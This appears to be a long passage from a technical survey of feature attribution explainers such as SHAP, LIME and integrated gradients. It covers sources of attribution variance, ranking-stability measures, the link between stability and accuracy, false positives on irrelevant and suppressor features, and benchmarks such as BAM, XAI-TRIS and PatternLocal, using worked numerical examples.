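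The first term is the variance due to the explainer, the second to the training seed, and the third to the training data. *Bringing Stability to Diffusion* (2025) uses the same double split to find the sources of noise in training a generative model.

The table shows made-up attributions for the word "free" in one email.

| Training set | Seed | First explainer run | Second explainer run | Average |
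|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| A | 2 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| B | 3 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| B | 4 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.24 |

The sample variance of two numbers is half their squared difference. Two explainer runs on the same classifier differ by 0.04, so the explainer's variance is 0.0008. The averages for two classifiers trained on the same data differ by 0.08, which gives a variance of 0.0032, but some of this is explainer noise that remains after averaging only two runs. Subtracting half of 0.0008 leaves 0.0028 for the training seed. The averages for the two training sets are 0.48 and 0.28, which gives a variance of 0.0200, and subtracting half of 0.0032 leaves 0.0184 for the training data. Of the total variance of 0.0220, the training data contribute 84%, the seed 13% and the explainer the rest.

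Two repetitions at each level are far too few, and even large experiments leave the shares of variance uncertain. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports such a breakdown for scores that grade automatic interpretations of a language model's internals. Paraphrasing accounts for 57% of the variance in one of these scores, with a 95% confidence interval from 38% to 80%.

Some possible sources of variation contribute nothing. Gradient saliency involves no sampling, so repeated runs on one classifier give identical attributions. Logistic regression with a standard (L2) penalty has a single best solution for given data and settings, as *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) notes, so a new seed doesn't change it. XGBoost, a popular method that builds decision trees one after another, is random only if each tree uses a random part of the data. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker,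 Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) turned this sampling off and got the same ranking from all 50 seeds. Varying only the seed would make such a model's attributions look perfectly stable, although a new training set could still change them.

The opposite mistake is to vary the data and keep the seed fixed. *What makes vertical federated learning work with thirteen samples?* (2026), a study of heat stress in corals, used gradient saliency to select features. The selected features overlapped less when only the seed changed than when only the training examples changed. The network's starting weights therefore influenced the ranking more than the data did, which is worrying for a method meant to find stress-related features.

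Many studies replace the bootstrap with random splits, such as training on a different 80% of the data each time. Any two of these training sets share most of their examples, which makes attributions look steadier than they would be with new data. For an estimate that behaves like an average, the variance across random samples of a fraction f of the data is only 1 − f times the variance across independent samples of the same size, or a fifth of it with 80% splits.

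### Comparing rankings

People usually read an attribution as a ranking, so most studies measure how well rankings agree. The Kendall tau distance is the share of feature pairs that two rankings put in opposite orders. It is 0 for identical rankings, 1 for reversed ones and ½ on average for random ones. Suppose that classifiers trained with three different seeds rank three words as follows:

- Seed 1: free, prize, Tuesday
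- Seed 2: prize, free, Tuesday
- Seed 3: free, Tuesday, prize

Seeds 1 and 2 disagree only about the order of "free" and "prize", one of the three pairs of features, so their distance is 1/3. Agreement between seeds is measured by averaging this distance over every pair of seeds. Here the average is 4/9, hardly better than chance.

Another common measure, the Jaccard similarity, compares only the top features in two rankings. It divides the number of features that appear in both top lists by the number that appear in either.

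| Seeds compared | Kendall tau distance | Jaccard similarity of the top two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 2 and 3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Seed 1 is equally far from seeds 2 and 3 by Kendall tau, but it shares both of its top two features with seed 2 and only one with seed 3.

The choice of stability measure can determine whether more accurate classifiers appear to have more stable attributions. Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, trained six classifiers to predict whether medical supplies travelled by air or by surface. They compared each classifier's SHAP rankings across all 190 pairs of 20 replications. Across all 47 features, logistic regression was the most stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.92. Two ensembles of decision trees were more accurate (about 87%, against 84%) but had correlations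 of only 0.76 to 0.79, because many of their features had almost no importance and changed places at random. On the top five features, these two ensembles were the most stable of the six classifiers, with Jaccard similarities of 0.76 and 0.80. The top-five comparison is the relevant one for someone who reads only the top of the list.

A small distance between two sets of attributions can hide a change in the order of the features. If three features have attributions of 0.31, 0.30 and 0.29, for example, a change of 0.02 is enough to reorder them. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) reran SHAP on several datasets and compared the disagreement between runs with reference levels from randomised attributions and rankings. The distance between the attributions hardly ever exceeded its reference level. But for one neural network trained on 45,000 credit records,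 the top three features differed by more than their reference level in 49% of comparisons.

Whether two features keep their order depends on the gap between their attributions relative to the noise. A lemma in *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (2026) puts a limit on how often they swap. If two attributions are independent, with means μ₁ > μ₂ and variances σ₁² and σ₂², then

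P(order reversed) ≤ (σ₁² + σ₂²) / (μ₁ − μ₂)²

If two features' attributions have standard deviations of 0.03 and means of 0.50 and 0.30, the lemma limits the chance that they swap order to 4.5%. With means of 0.50 and 0.45, the limit rises to 72%, which guarantees very little. The limit is conservative because the lemma allows for any distribution. If the attributions are normally distributed, the second pair swaps about 12% of the time.

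Caraker and colleagues checked the normal version on 1,325 feature pairs from six datasets. Each of the 228 pairs whose gap exceeded 1.96 times the noise flipped less than 5% of the time. The pairs that flip most are correlated features of similar importance. In a breast tumour dataset, "worst perimeter" and "worst area" have a correlation of 0.98, and their order flipped 48% of the time. Two other features with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance flipped 2% of the time.

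### How much each source contributes

Caraker and colleagues used the same tumour data (569 samples, 30 features) to test what happens when the test inputs change. They trained 50 XGBoost models and called a pair of features unstable if its order flipped more than 10% of the time. Of the 435 pairs, 162 (37%) were unstable when each seed also divided the data into new training and test sets, compared with 102 (23%) when every model had the same sets.

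They say the changing test set causes the difference, which would mean it accounts for over a third of the apparent instability. But new splits also change which rows the model trains on, so part of the difference is real attribution variance. Separating the two effects would require a third run with new training rows and a fixed test set.

Another of their comparisons comes closer to this. Changing only the seed made 67 pairs unstable, and changing only the training rows made 45 unstable. The 45 is probably too low, because the training sets were 80% subsamples of the same data and overlapped heavily. The 67 should in principle be close to the 102 from the earlier experiment, which also varied only the seed. Counts of unstable pairs evidently depend a good deal on the details of the setup, so 23% is better evidence that the seed matters than of the size of its effect.

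On these data, the explainer caused far less instability than retraining did. For a neural network explained with a sampling version of SHAP, retraining made 87% of pairs unstable, while rerunning SHAP on a single network made 11% unstable. SHAP fills in absent features with values from a set of background examples, and increasing this set from 50 to 200 examples reduced the 11% to 4%.

Whether retraining or the explainer causes more disagreement can depend on the size of the dataset. Hwang and colleagues varied the training seed and the explainer's background sample separately on four datasets. Retraining generally caused more disagreement than rerunning SHAP on the two small datasets, with 392 and 988 records, but the explainer caused more on the two large ones, with about 45,000 each. This is consistent with the role of estimation error, since a classifier fitted to more data tends to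 vary less, while SHAP still uses the same 100 background examples. The comparison doesn't fully separate the sources of variation, because they didn't combine every training seed with every explainer seed, and their settings left some of SHAP's own randomness uncontrolled.

Reducing the explainer's variance can make its attributions worse. Hwang and colleagues also replaced the random background examples with a small set of cluster averages, a standard option in SHAP. Repeated runs then agreed much better with each other but often disagreed with the attributions obtained from the full background data. For decision trees on the 45,000 credit records, the top three features differed from the full-background result by more than the reference level in 89% of comparisons when using cluster averages, compared with 6% when using random background examples.

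### Why scores spread out as they fall

Attribution scores can spread out on harder tasks for purely arithmetical reasons. Suppose an explanation passes if its top-ranked feature is relevant and fails otherwise, with scores of 1 and 0. If a proportion p of explanations pass, the mean score is p. Passing scores lie 1 − p above the mean and failing ones lie p below it, so the variance is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

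and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)).

| Share that pass (p) | Standard deviation across inputs | Standard error of the mean, 100 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.14 | 0.014 |
| 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.030 |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.040 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.050 |
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.030 |

A fall in the pass rate from 98% to 50% more than triples the standard deviation, even if the explainer has not become more erratic. Below 50% the standard deviation shrinks again, so an explainer that nearly always fails looks as consistent as one that nearly always succeeds. For other scores between 0 and 1, such as AUROC, p(1 − p) is the largest variance possible at a mean of p. Scores therefore have less room to vary when their mean is close to 1 than when it is nearer 0.5.

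The spread across inputs also doesn't show how much attributions vary between training runs. For example, an evaluator might retrain a classifier with several seeds and find that 50 of 100 molecules have passing explanations on each run. The same 50 molecules might pass every time, or each molecule might pass for half of the seeds. The standard deviation across inputs is 0.5 in both cases, but the attributions are perfectly repeatable in the first and close to random in the second.

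The law of total variance separates these cases too. If pᵢ is the share of seeds for which molecule i passes, then

p(1 − p) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of pᵢ across molecules

One part of the variation comes from retraining, and the other comes from some molecules being harder than others. In the first case, all of the 0.25 comes from differences between molecules, and in the second, all of it comes from retraining. To tell the two sources apart, the evaluator has to record each input's score for each seed instead of only the averages.

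A published "plus or minus" may refer to any of these spreads. A pass rate of 0.80 on 100 inputs could appear as 0.80 ± 0.40 (the standard deviation across inputs) or 0.80 ± 0.04 (the standard error), and the spread over seeds or tasks would give different numbers. Balfaqih and Arief report an accuracy of 86.8 ± 0.9% for one of their tree ensembles. The 0.9 is the standard deviation over 100 runs, each with a new data split, so it combines the effects of training data, seed and test inputs. The standard error of the mean would be about a tenth of that. They also report spreads over the 190 pairs of replications, which are not independent measurements because each of the 20 replications appears in 19 pairs.

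An average over a dataset can also hide unstable explanations of individual inputs. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, reran LIME on the same photograph and classifier with a new seed and got a visibly different map. This sensitivity did not show up in the average scores over their 1,735 photographs because improvements on some images offset losses on others.

A table in *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) shows how much scores vary when only the seed changes. The method learns which internal components of a language model, such as its attention heads, matter for a task, rather than which input features matter. Because the model stays the same for every seed, the variation comes from the attribution method. One score measures how well the model's behaviour survives when only the top-ranked components keep their normal activity. On ARC-Easy, a set of school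 science questions, the standard deviation of this score over three seeds was 0.194 for Llama and 0.025 for Gemma, although the means were nearly equal at 2.17 and 2.19.

The spread was largest on the harder ARC-Challenge questions, which the researchers ran only for Llama. The mean over three seeds was 2.50, with a standard deviation of 0.426. One seed scored 2.99 and the other two averaged about 2.26, so a paper that used only the high-scoring seed would have overstated the mean by a fifth. This score has no upper limit. A second score for the same runs, based on how often the model still preferred the right answer, can't exceed 1, and its standard deviation was only 0.008.

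Three seeds are too few to conclude that harder questions make attributions less stable. If the scores are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from half to six times the estimate.

### Stability and accuracy

Liu and Udell (2020), in *Impact of Accuracy on Model Interpretations*, ran the first direct test of whether less accurate classifiers have less stable attributions. They used 25 real two-class datasets, held out 30% of each for testing, and lowered accuracy by shrinking the training set. At each training-set size, they drew 200 bootstrap samples, trained several kinds of classifier on each, and ranked the features with methods such as SHAP, LIME and the size of regression weights. They measured stability with a version of Kendall tau that covers the top ten features and weights a swap involving rank k by 1/k, so changes near the top count most.

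They then sorted the results into three bands by the classifier's F1: 0.5 to 0.65, 0.65 to 0.8, and 0.8 to 1. Average stability rose with F1, both for rankings of features across the whole model and for explanations of single predictions. XGBoost with SHAP was the most stable in the lowest band, while plain logistic regression gave the most stable whole-model rankings in the highest. For most methods, the distribution of stability in the lower two bands had two peaks, so rankings were fairly stable on some datasets and unstable on others with similar accuracy.

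The experiment doesn't show that accuracy itself matters, because accuracy and sample size changed together. As in the linear model, a smaller training set makes the fitted weights more variable and also lowers accuracy, so stability would have risen with F1 even if accuracy had no effect of its own. The bands also contain different datasets, because a dataset on which no classifier exceeds an F1 of 0.7 never appears in the top band. However, Liu and Udell saw the same trend within individual datasets.

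They also reported "trueness", the share of runs that return the most common top three features. If the most common top three appears in 120 of the 200 runs, trueness is 0.6. The correct top three then appears in at most 60% of runs, and may not appear in any. Despite the measure's name, its rise with F1 is therefore further evidence about stability, and little evidence about whether the attributions were right.

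In a larger study, *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025) found no general link between a model's accuracy and the stability of its feature rankings. They tested 14 ways of ranking features on 13 classification and 13 regression datasets, with 100 random splits of each. For each dataset, they plotted the methods' stability against the models' accuracy. Most of the fitted lines were flat, and only two datasets had a significant slope. One was a small genetic dataset on which neural networks predicted poorly and gave unstable rankings. They also plotted stability against accuracy across datasets for each method, and none of those slopes was significant after correction for the number of tests.

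Gan and colleagues conclude that accuracy is not a reliable guide to stability. Their data support this for the most common practical case, choosing among several models for one dataset. On five of the classification datasets, methods with similar accuracy differed widely in stability. But a link between accuracy and stability is also harder to detect when accuracies are similar, because a line fitted over a narrow range of accuracies has a very uncertain slope.

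The comparison across datasets has a further weakness, because chance agreement depends on the number of features. Two random top-ten lists would share about six features in the study's dried bean dataset, which has 16 features, but almost none in its tumour dataset, which has 13,244. Differences this large could easily hide a modest effect of accuracy.

The two studies' results are compatible. Liu and Udell changed the amount of data, which directly changes estimation error. Gan and colleagues kept the data the same and changed the method, and different methods can reach the same accuracy with very different amounts of accidental weight. Neither study compared a noisy task with many examples to a clean task with few. The linear model predicts that, in such a comparison, the less accurate classifier can have equally stable attributions.

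Bansal and colleagues found a case in which the less accurate classifiers had steadier attributions. They compared two ordinary image classifiers with versions trained to resist small malicious changes to the image. This training lowered accuracy from 69% to 51% for one and from 76% to 56% for the other. The resistant versions' gradient maps changed far less when the researchers added random noise to the image, and their other attributions changed less when the researchers varied the explainer's settings. The study tested sensitivity to the input and the settings without retraining the classifiers, so it doesn't measure attribution variance itself. But it shows that how a classifier was trained can affect the steadiness of its attributions more than a difference of 20 percentage points in accuracy does.

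High accuracy doesn't guarantee stability either. Networks trained on the influenza data kept near-perfect test performance while their SHAP rankings drifted. Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues found a similar pattern when they changed only the seed (*On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, 2025). They further trained one pretrained speech model with nine seeds to recognise a speaker's gender, a speaker's identity or the intent of a spoken command. Accuracy was at least 99% on every task, and the nine versions gave almost identical predictions.

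For each recording, they took the 20% of the input with the highest attributions in each of two versions and measured the overlap, then averaged it over the recordings. Random attributions would overlap by about 20%. The overlap was below 60% for most combinations of explainer and task. LIME was often barely above chance, and integrated gradients usually had the highest overlap.

Saliency and integrated gradients involve no random sampling, so each method's disagreement across networks comes from the networks themselves. LIME does sample randomly, and the study didn't rerun it on a single network, so we can't tell how much of its disagreement is noise. Shen and colleagues suspect that the inputs are too fine-grained. A few seconds of sound contain tens of thousands of values, which largely repeat one another, so each has only a tiny effect.

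Their last experiment supports this. When they silenced whole words instead of 10-millisecond slices, the same networks' attributions for the intent of commands agreed much more. Adding up the 10-millisecond attributions within each word had not had this effect. Agreement did not improve consistently for gender and speaker identity, probably because the clues to a person's voice run through the whole recording and a network can use any of them.

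## Counting importance given to irrelevant features

Attributions can be stable and still give importance to irrelevant features, as with the classifier that relied on snow. Researchers can count these errors only if they know which features are irrelevant, so most of the evidence comes from synthetic data or from features they added deliberately.

### Measures for inputs with known relevant features

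Importance mass error (IME) is the share of the total absolute attribution that falls on irrelevant features:

IME = 1 − (sum of |aᵢ| over relevant features) / (sum of |aᵢ| over all features)

This is 1 minus the precision that Zhang and colleagues use, and the irrelevant share in the linear model is the same quantity.

IME ignores relevant features that get no importance, so an attribution that puts all its importance on one relevant pixel has a perfect IME of 0. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) chose IME for this reason in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, because a classifier may need only some of the relevant pixels and an explainer shouldn't be penalized for leaving out the rest.

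The number of irrelevant features also affects IME. Spreading importance evenly gives an IME of 0.8 over ten features, two of them relevant, and 0.94 over a 64 × 64 image with 256 relevant pixels. An IME of 0.8 is therefore no better than an even spread in the first case but clearly better in the second.

AUROC uses only the order of the attributions, so it can disagree with IME about which explainer is better.

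| | Two relevant features | Eight irrelevant features | IME | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer A | 0.11 and 0.11 | 0.10 each | 0.78 | 1 |
| Explainer B | 0.50 and 0.05 | one at 0.10, the rest at 0 | 0.15 | 0.94 |

Explainer A ranks the two relevant features highest, which is enough for a reader who uses only the ranking. But its attributions are so close in size that they suggest all ten features matter about equally.

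Neither measure depends on where in an image the misplaced importance lies. The earth mover's distance does. It is the least effort needed to move the importance onto the relevant pixels, where effort is the amount moved times how far it moves. Importance just outside an object therefore adds less to the total than the same amount in a far corner of the image.

### Planting irrelevant features

An evaluator can add columns of random numbers to a real dataset, retrain the classifier and set a threshold at the largest attribution any random column receives. Real features with attributions below the threshold are hard to distinguish from noise.

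One random column is too few to set a reliable threshold. If an irrelevant feature behaves like the random columns, it is equally likely to take any place in a ranking with m of them, so it ranks above all of them with probability 1/(m + 1). With one column, half of the irrelevant features would pass the threshold on average. With 19 columns, one in 20 would pass, which is an average of fewer than one of the fifteen irrelevant features in the linear model.

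The threshold only catches false positives due to estimation error. It misses shortcuts, which easily get more importance than random numbers. The extra columns also add to the estimation error when data are scarce, and they need to resemble the real features. A random yes-or-no column, for example, would not have received the importance that the forest of trees gave to the Titanic passengers' ID numbers.

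Planted features can also be meaningful to people. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) built the BAM benchmark by pasting objects such as dogs and backpacks into photographs of scenes such as bedrooms and corn fields. They made 1,000 images for each combination of ten objects and ten scenes, then trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. Removing the objects raised the scene network's accuracy from 94.0% to 95.5%, while replacing the scenery with grey reduced it to chance. An explainer that highlights the objects for the scene network is therefore mostly producing false positives.

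Yang and Kim used three comparisons rather than simply measuring how much importance the objects received, because an explainer that returned 0 for every pixel would look perfect by that measure.

- The model contrast score is the average attribution of the object's pixels for the object network, minus that for the scene network.
- The input dependence rate is the share of images in which the scene network's attribution for an object is lower than for the scenery it covers.
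- The input independence rate is the share of images in which an added patch changes the attribution of its region by less than 10%. The patch looks like a dog, but Yang and Kim optimised it to leave the network's output almost unchanged.

Subtracting either rate from 1 gives a false positive rate. Plain gradient saliency and Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse map from a network's last convolutional layer, had the fewest false positives. Most of the other explainers, including integrated gradients, gave the dog-like patch much more importance than the scenery it replaced in over 80% of images. Integrated gradients probably did this because it multiplies the slope by the distance from the baseline, so conspicuous pixels tend to get larger attributions. Gradient saliency often avoided highlighting irrelevant objects, but its low contrast score means that it often didn't clearly highlight them when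 they became relevant either.

Another of Yang and Kim's experiments shows that accuracy can reveal little about the features a network uses. They trained ten networks to classify scenes, the first with a dog pasted into every image of one scene class, the second with dogs in two classes, and so on up to all ten. Bamboo forest was always one of the classes with dogs. On bamboo forests with a dog, all ten networks were 92% to 98% accurate. Without the dog, accuracy dropped to between 75% and 81% for the six networks trained with dogs in one to six classes, and stayed at 93% for the other four. An explainer should therefore give the dog more importance for the first six networks than for the other four, and Grad-CAM came close to matching this difference.

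BAM is less informative about weak classifiers because its main networks were over 90% accurate. Yang and Kim also scored only correctly classified images, so that the networks' mistakes would not affect the explainers' scores.

### Inputs with nothing to find

A null input, such as a molecule without the target pattern, contains nothing that the attribution should single out. AUROC is undefined for it because there are no relevant features to compare with irrelevant ones. IME is 1 for any attribution that isn't zero everywhere, so it can't distinguish evenly spread importance from a single false peak.

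Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk (2025), in *B-XAIC Dataset*, instead test whether any attribution is an outlier. They use the interquartile-range rule, which many people know from box plots. Let Q₁ and Q₃ be the values that cut off the lowest and highest quarters of the attributions. The rule flags any attribution outside the two fences

Q₁ − 1.5 × (Q₃ − Q₁) and Q₃ + 1.5 × (Q₃ − Q₁)

An input scores 1 if the rule flags nothing and 0 otherwise.

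Suppose an explainer gives the eight atoms of a null molecule attributions of 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 0.12, 0.13, 0.14, 0.15 and 0.40. With the usual interpolation, Q₁ is 0.1175 and Q₃ is 0.1425, so the interquartile range is 0.025. The upper fence is 0.1425 + 1.5 × 0.025 = 0.18, and the lower fence is 0.08. The attribution of 0.40 is above the upper fence, so the molecule scores 0.

The verdict stays the same if all of an explainer's attributions are multiplied by a constant or have a constant added to them. This is useful because explainers use very different scales. Proszewska and colleagues found that one explainer gave every atom of a null molecule a value near 0 while another gave every atom about 4.5, and neither ranked any atom as notably more important than the rest. A classifier may also have to check every atom equally to establish that a pattern is absent, and the rule doesn't penalise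 the even attributions that result.

The test has some blind spots:

- It ignores the size of an outlier. Changing the 0.40 to 0.19 would still give a score of 0.
- It can miss a large group of false positives. If five atoms have attributions of 0.10 and three have 0.40, Q₃ is 0.40 and the upper fence is 0.85, so the molecule passes.
- It is very strict with explainers that return exact zeros. If seven atoms have 0 and one has 0.01, both fences are 0 and the molecule fails.
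- An explainer that always gives every atom the same value passes every time, so the test only makes sense alongside a score for inputs that do contain the pattern. In the molecular tests, many explainers did well on one and poorly on the other.

### How often pure noise fails the test

Some null inputs fail by chance. If attributions are normally distributed, about 0.7% of them lie outside the fences, a figure that Lin, Zhang and Tong (2025), in *When Tukey meets Chauvenet*, cite and reproduce in simulations. The average molecule in the B-XAIC dataset has about 35 atoms. If their attributions are independent, the chance that the rule flags at least one is

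1 − 0.993³⁵ ≈ 22%

| Attributions per input | Chance that pure noise fails |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13% |
| 35 | 22% |
| 60 | 34% |
| 100 | 50% |

The true rates are higher, especially for small inputs, because the quartiles also vary by chance. When the middle half of the values happens to lie close together, the fences are too narrow and ordinary values fall outside them.

The chance of failure depends on the distribution of the noise as well as the size of the input. Many evaluators take the absolute values of attributions before scoring them. For normal noise, this leaves most values near zero with one long tail, which puts 1.6% of them above the upper fence. The chance of failure with 35 atoms doubles to 44%. In one of Lin and colleagues' simulations, the rule flagged 1,104 of 50,000 values (2.2%) from a distribution with heavier tails than the normal. At that rate, noise would fail more than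 half of the time with 35 atoms.

A pass rate of 78% on 35-atom molecules may mean only that the explainer adds a little random noise. The same explainer would look worse on larger molecules, passing at most 66% of those with 60 atoms. An evaluator can get a baseline by running the test on random numbers, one per atom, processed in the same way as the attributions. This baseline is only approximate for graph networks, because they pass information between neighbouring atoms, which tend to have similar attributions.

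Another remedy is to widen the fences. Lin and colleagues replace the multiplier of 1.5 with one that grows with the sample size n:

k = Φ⁻¹(1 − 0.25/n)/1.35 − 0.5

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching value of a standard normal variable. With these fences, the rule flags an average of 0.5 values per normally distributed sample, whatever the sample size. This suits a search for outliers but not a pass-or-fail test. For 35 atoms, the multiplier is 1.31, stricter than 1.5, and about 40% of pure-noise inputs would fail.

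The null-input test needs a limit on the chance of flagging even one value. *ChauBoxplot and AdaptiveBoxplot* (Tong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes software that can hold this chance to about 5% by setting the fences with Holm's procedure, which adjusts for the number of values tested. Lin and colleagues also cite an older result that a multiplier of about 2.2 does the same for samples of up to 300 normally distributed values. In the eight-atom example, this multiplier raises the upper fence from 0.18 to 0.20, and the 0.40 still fails.

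### Suppressor variables

So far, false positives have come from noise, shortcuts or the explainer. They can also come from a classifier that does its job perfectly.

Suppose a classifier has two inputs, x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, and must predict the sign of s. The signal s and the disturbance d are independent normal variables with mean 0 and equal variance. Because x₂ contains only the disturbance, it predicts the label no better than chance.

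A classifier that uses only x₁ predicts the sign of s + d. It is wrong only when d has the opposite sign to s and is also larger, which happens with probability ½ × ½. It is therefore 75% accurate, and it gives x₂ no weight. The perfect classifier uses x₁ − x₂, which equals s. Its weights are 1 and −1, so half of its total absolute weight is on x₂. (SHAP gives x₂ a little less, 41%, because x₁ varies more.)

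Under the task ground truth, x₂ is irrelevant, so IME rises from 0 to 0.5 as accuracy rises from 75% to 100%. A classifier that partly cancels the disturbance, with x₁ − ½x₂, is 85% accurate and has a third of its weight on x₂. False positives therefore increase with accuracy, the reverse of what happens with accidental weights. More training data would only make the estimate of the weight on x₂ more precise.

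A feature like x₂ is called a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a model can predict the disease better by adjusting for the patient's age. In photographs, the background can show how strong the light is, which helps a classifier correct the object's brightness.

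Unlike suppressors, shortcuts predict the label in the training data. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) points out that explainers don't distinguish suppressors from confounders, variables that create misleading associations between the inputs and the label. Retraining on new samples doesn't separate them either, because the model still gives weight to both.

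### Is importance given to a suppressor an error?

Haufe and colleagues argue that, for most uses of attributions, an explainer should give a feature importance only if the feature, taken alone, has a statistical association with the label. They call this requirement the statistical association property. Popular explainers, including SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients, do not meet it.

They argue that without this property, people draw false conclusions. A doctor who sees that age was important may conclude that age raises the risk of the disease, or distrust a sound model because age shouldn't matter. A researcher may look for a biological mechanism that doesn't exist. In a hiring model, weight on a person's sex may look like discrimination when the model is removing the influence of sex from another feature. In the perfect classifier above, for example, x₂ has half the weight, but the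 output equals s, which is independent of x₂.

The opposing view is that an attribution should describe the classifier, which does use x₂. If the sensor for x₂ broke and always returned 0, accuracy would fall from 100% to 75%. An engineer deciding which sensors to keep needs to know this. The axioms of Sundararajan and colleagues also require an explainer to credit a feature if changing that feature alone changes the output. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) describes both meanings of importance, influence on the model's decision and statistical relation to the label, and argues that an important feature should be statistically related to the label.

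Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer may want to know every feature a model uses, for example to remove the unused ones. But they object to treating a drop in accuracy after removing a feature as proof that an attribution is correct. Removing x₂ always lowers the perfect classifier's accuracy, so this test favors the explainers that they consider wrong.

The statistical association property excludes some features that determine the label. If the label is the sign of s₁ × s₂, for two independent signals centred on zero, then neither signal alone is associated with it. Relaxing the property to include features that become informative in combination with others would also include suppressors, because x₂ is informative once x₁ is known. Separating the two cases requires knowing how the data were generated, because s₂ helps to determine the label while d only disturbs a measurement. This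 is usually known only for synthetic data.

Importance on a suppressor is therefore a false positive by the task ground truth but correct by the model ground truth.

### Testing explainers on images with suppressors

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, built a benchmark to measure how much suppressors mislead explainers. It consists of 64 × 64 images in which a T-shaped or L-shaped block, or both, appears on a noisy background. Each image is a weighted sum,

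image = α × shape + (1 − α) × background

where a larger α means a stronger signal. In the simplest task, the class determines which shape appears, and each shape has a fixed place. In another, the shapes can be anywhere and in any of four orientations. In a third, called XOR, every image contains both shapes, each either brighter or darker than the background, and the class depends on whether they match. A fourth task multiplies the shape with the background instead of adding them.

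The background determines whether there are suppressors. In white noise, every pixel varies independently, so the pixels around a shape contain no information about the noise on it. Smoothing the noise makes nearby pixels similar. A classifier can then use the pixels next to a shape to estimate the noise on the shape and subtract it, just as x₂ helps to correct x₁.

Clark and colleagues tested sixteen explainers on three types of classifier. In most cases, attributions were worse with smoothed noise than with white noise. On two of the tasks with smoothed noise, a simple edge-detection filter that doesn't use the classifier scored better than nearly all the explainers.

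The classifiers were often more accurate in the setting with the worse attributions. On the simplest task, logistic regression was 89.7% accurate with white noise and 100% accurate with smoothed noise, even though the signal was weaker with smoothed noise (α was 0.02 instead of 0.03). This fits the two-feature example, but it doesn't isolate the effect of accuracy, because the background and the signal strength both changed. The researchers also chose signal strengths at which accuracy was at least 80%, and explained only images that every suitable classifier got right.

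### PatternLocal

Gjølbye and colleagues developed PatternLocal to reduce the importance assigned to suppressors. It extends Pattern, an earlier correction for linear models that replaces each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output. In the two-feature example, the perfect classifier outputs s. If s and d have a variance of 1, this output has a covariance of 1 with x₁ and 0 with x₂, so Pattern gives the suppressor x₂ no importance.

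A non-linear classifier has no single set of weights to correct, so PatternLocal works around one input at a time.

1. It simplifies the input if necessary, for example by grouping the pixels of an image into patches.
2. It uses LIME or a similar explainer to fit a linear model to the classifier near the input. This gives each feature a weight wᵢ.
3. It applies this linear model to real training examples, which gives each example an output ỹ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, and gives more weight to examples close to the input.
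4. It computes each feature's attribution from the weighted examples as aᵢ = Cov(xᵢ, ỹ) / (Var(ỹ) + λ). The constant λ keeps the estimates stable when there are few examples nearby.

Using ỹ instead of the true labels ties the result to the classifier. With the true labels, the method would describe the task.

Gjølbye and colleagues illustrate this with a label that is the sign of s₁ × s₂ and inputs x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d. The perfect classifier uses the sign of (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃). Close to any input, its linear approximation ỹ has weights that satisfy w₁ − w₂ + w₃ = 0. The covariance between x₃ and ỹ is this sum times the variance of d, so it is also 0. In a simulation, LIME, SHAP and gradients gave x₃ substantial importance, while PatternLocal gave it almost none.

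The derivation assumes that features near the explained input have the same covariances as in the whole dataset. This is approximately true only when the neighbourhood is wide. In the two-feature example, if the weighting follows a normal curve with the same standard deviation as d, the correction leaves a third of the importance on x₂. A very narrow neighbourhood would leave half on x₂, the same as with no correction.

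PatternLocal was tested on three of the XAI-TRIS tasks over a range of signal strengths and scored with both IME and the earth mover's distance. It clearly beat the other explainers on XOR and on the task with moving shapes. With smoothed noise and moving shapes, however, the edge filters did as well or better. A separate XOR test held α at 0.2 and gradually replaced white noise with smoothed noise. Every other method got worse, while PatternLocal stayed about the same, which is good evidence that it deals with suppressors in particular.

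The comparison probably favours PatternLocal. The researchers tuned each explainer on validation images by minimising its distance from the true answer, separately for each task and signal strength. This isn't possible with real data, where the true answer is unknown. PatternLocal also had four settings to tune, while LIME had one and gradient saliency had none.

PatternLocal's results were also weaker on brain scans with artificial lesions. When all the importance in each scan was counted, its IME was 0.97, about the same as LIME's, while integrated gradients had 0.89. When only regions with an importance above 0.9 were counted, PatternLocal had the best earth mover's distance, but its IME of 0.83 was still higher than that of all five gradient-based methods. The results of those five methods varied far more from scan to scan, so PatternLocal may be more dependable when only the strongest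 regions matter.

All the classifiers in these experiments were more than 90% accurate, even where the signal was weak, so the results don't cover classifiers that fail to cancel the disturbance. The two-feature example suggests that the correction would do worse for those classifiers. The table shows Pattern applied to classifiers that cancel different amounts of d.

| Classifier uses | Accuracy | Share of weight on x₂ | Share on x₂ after correction |
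|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 75% | 0% | 33% |
| x₁ − 0.5x₂ | 85% | 33% | 25% |
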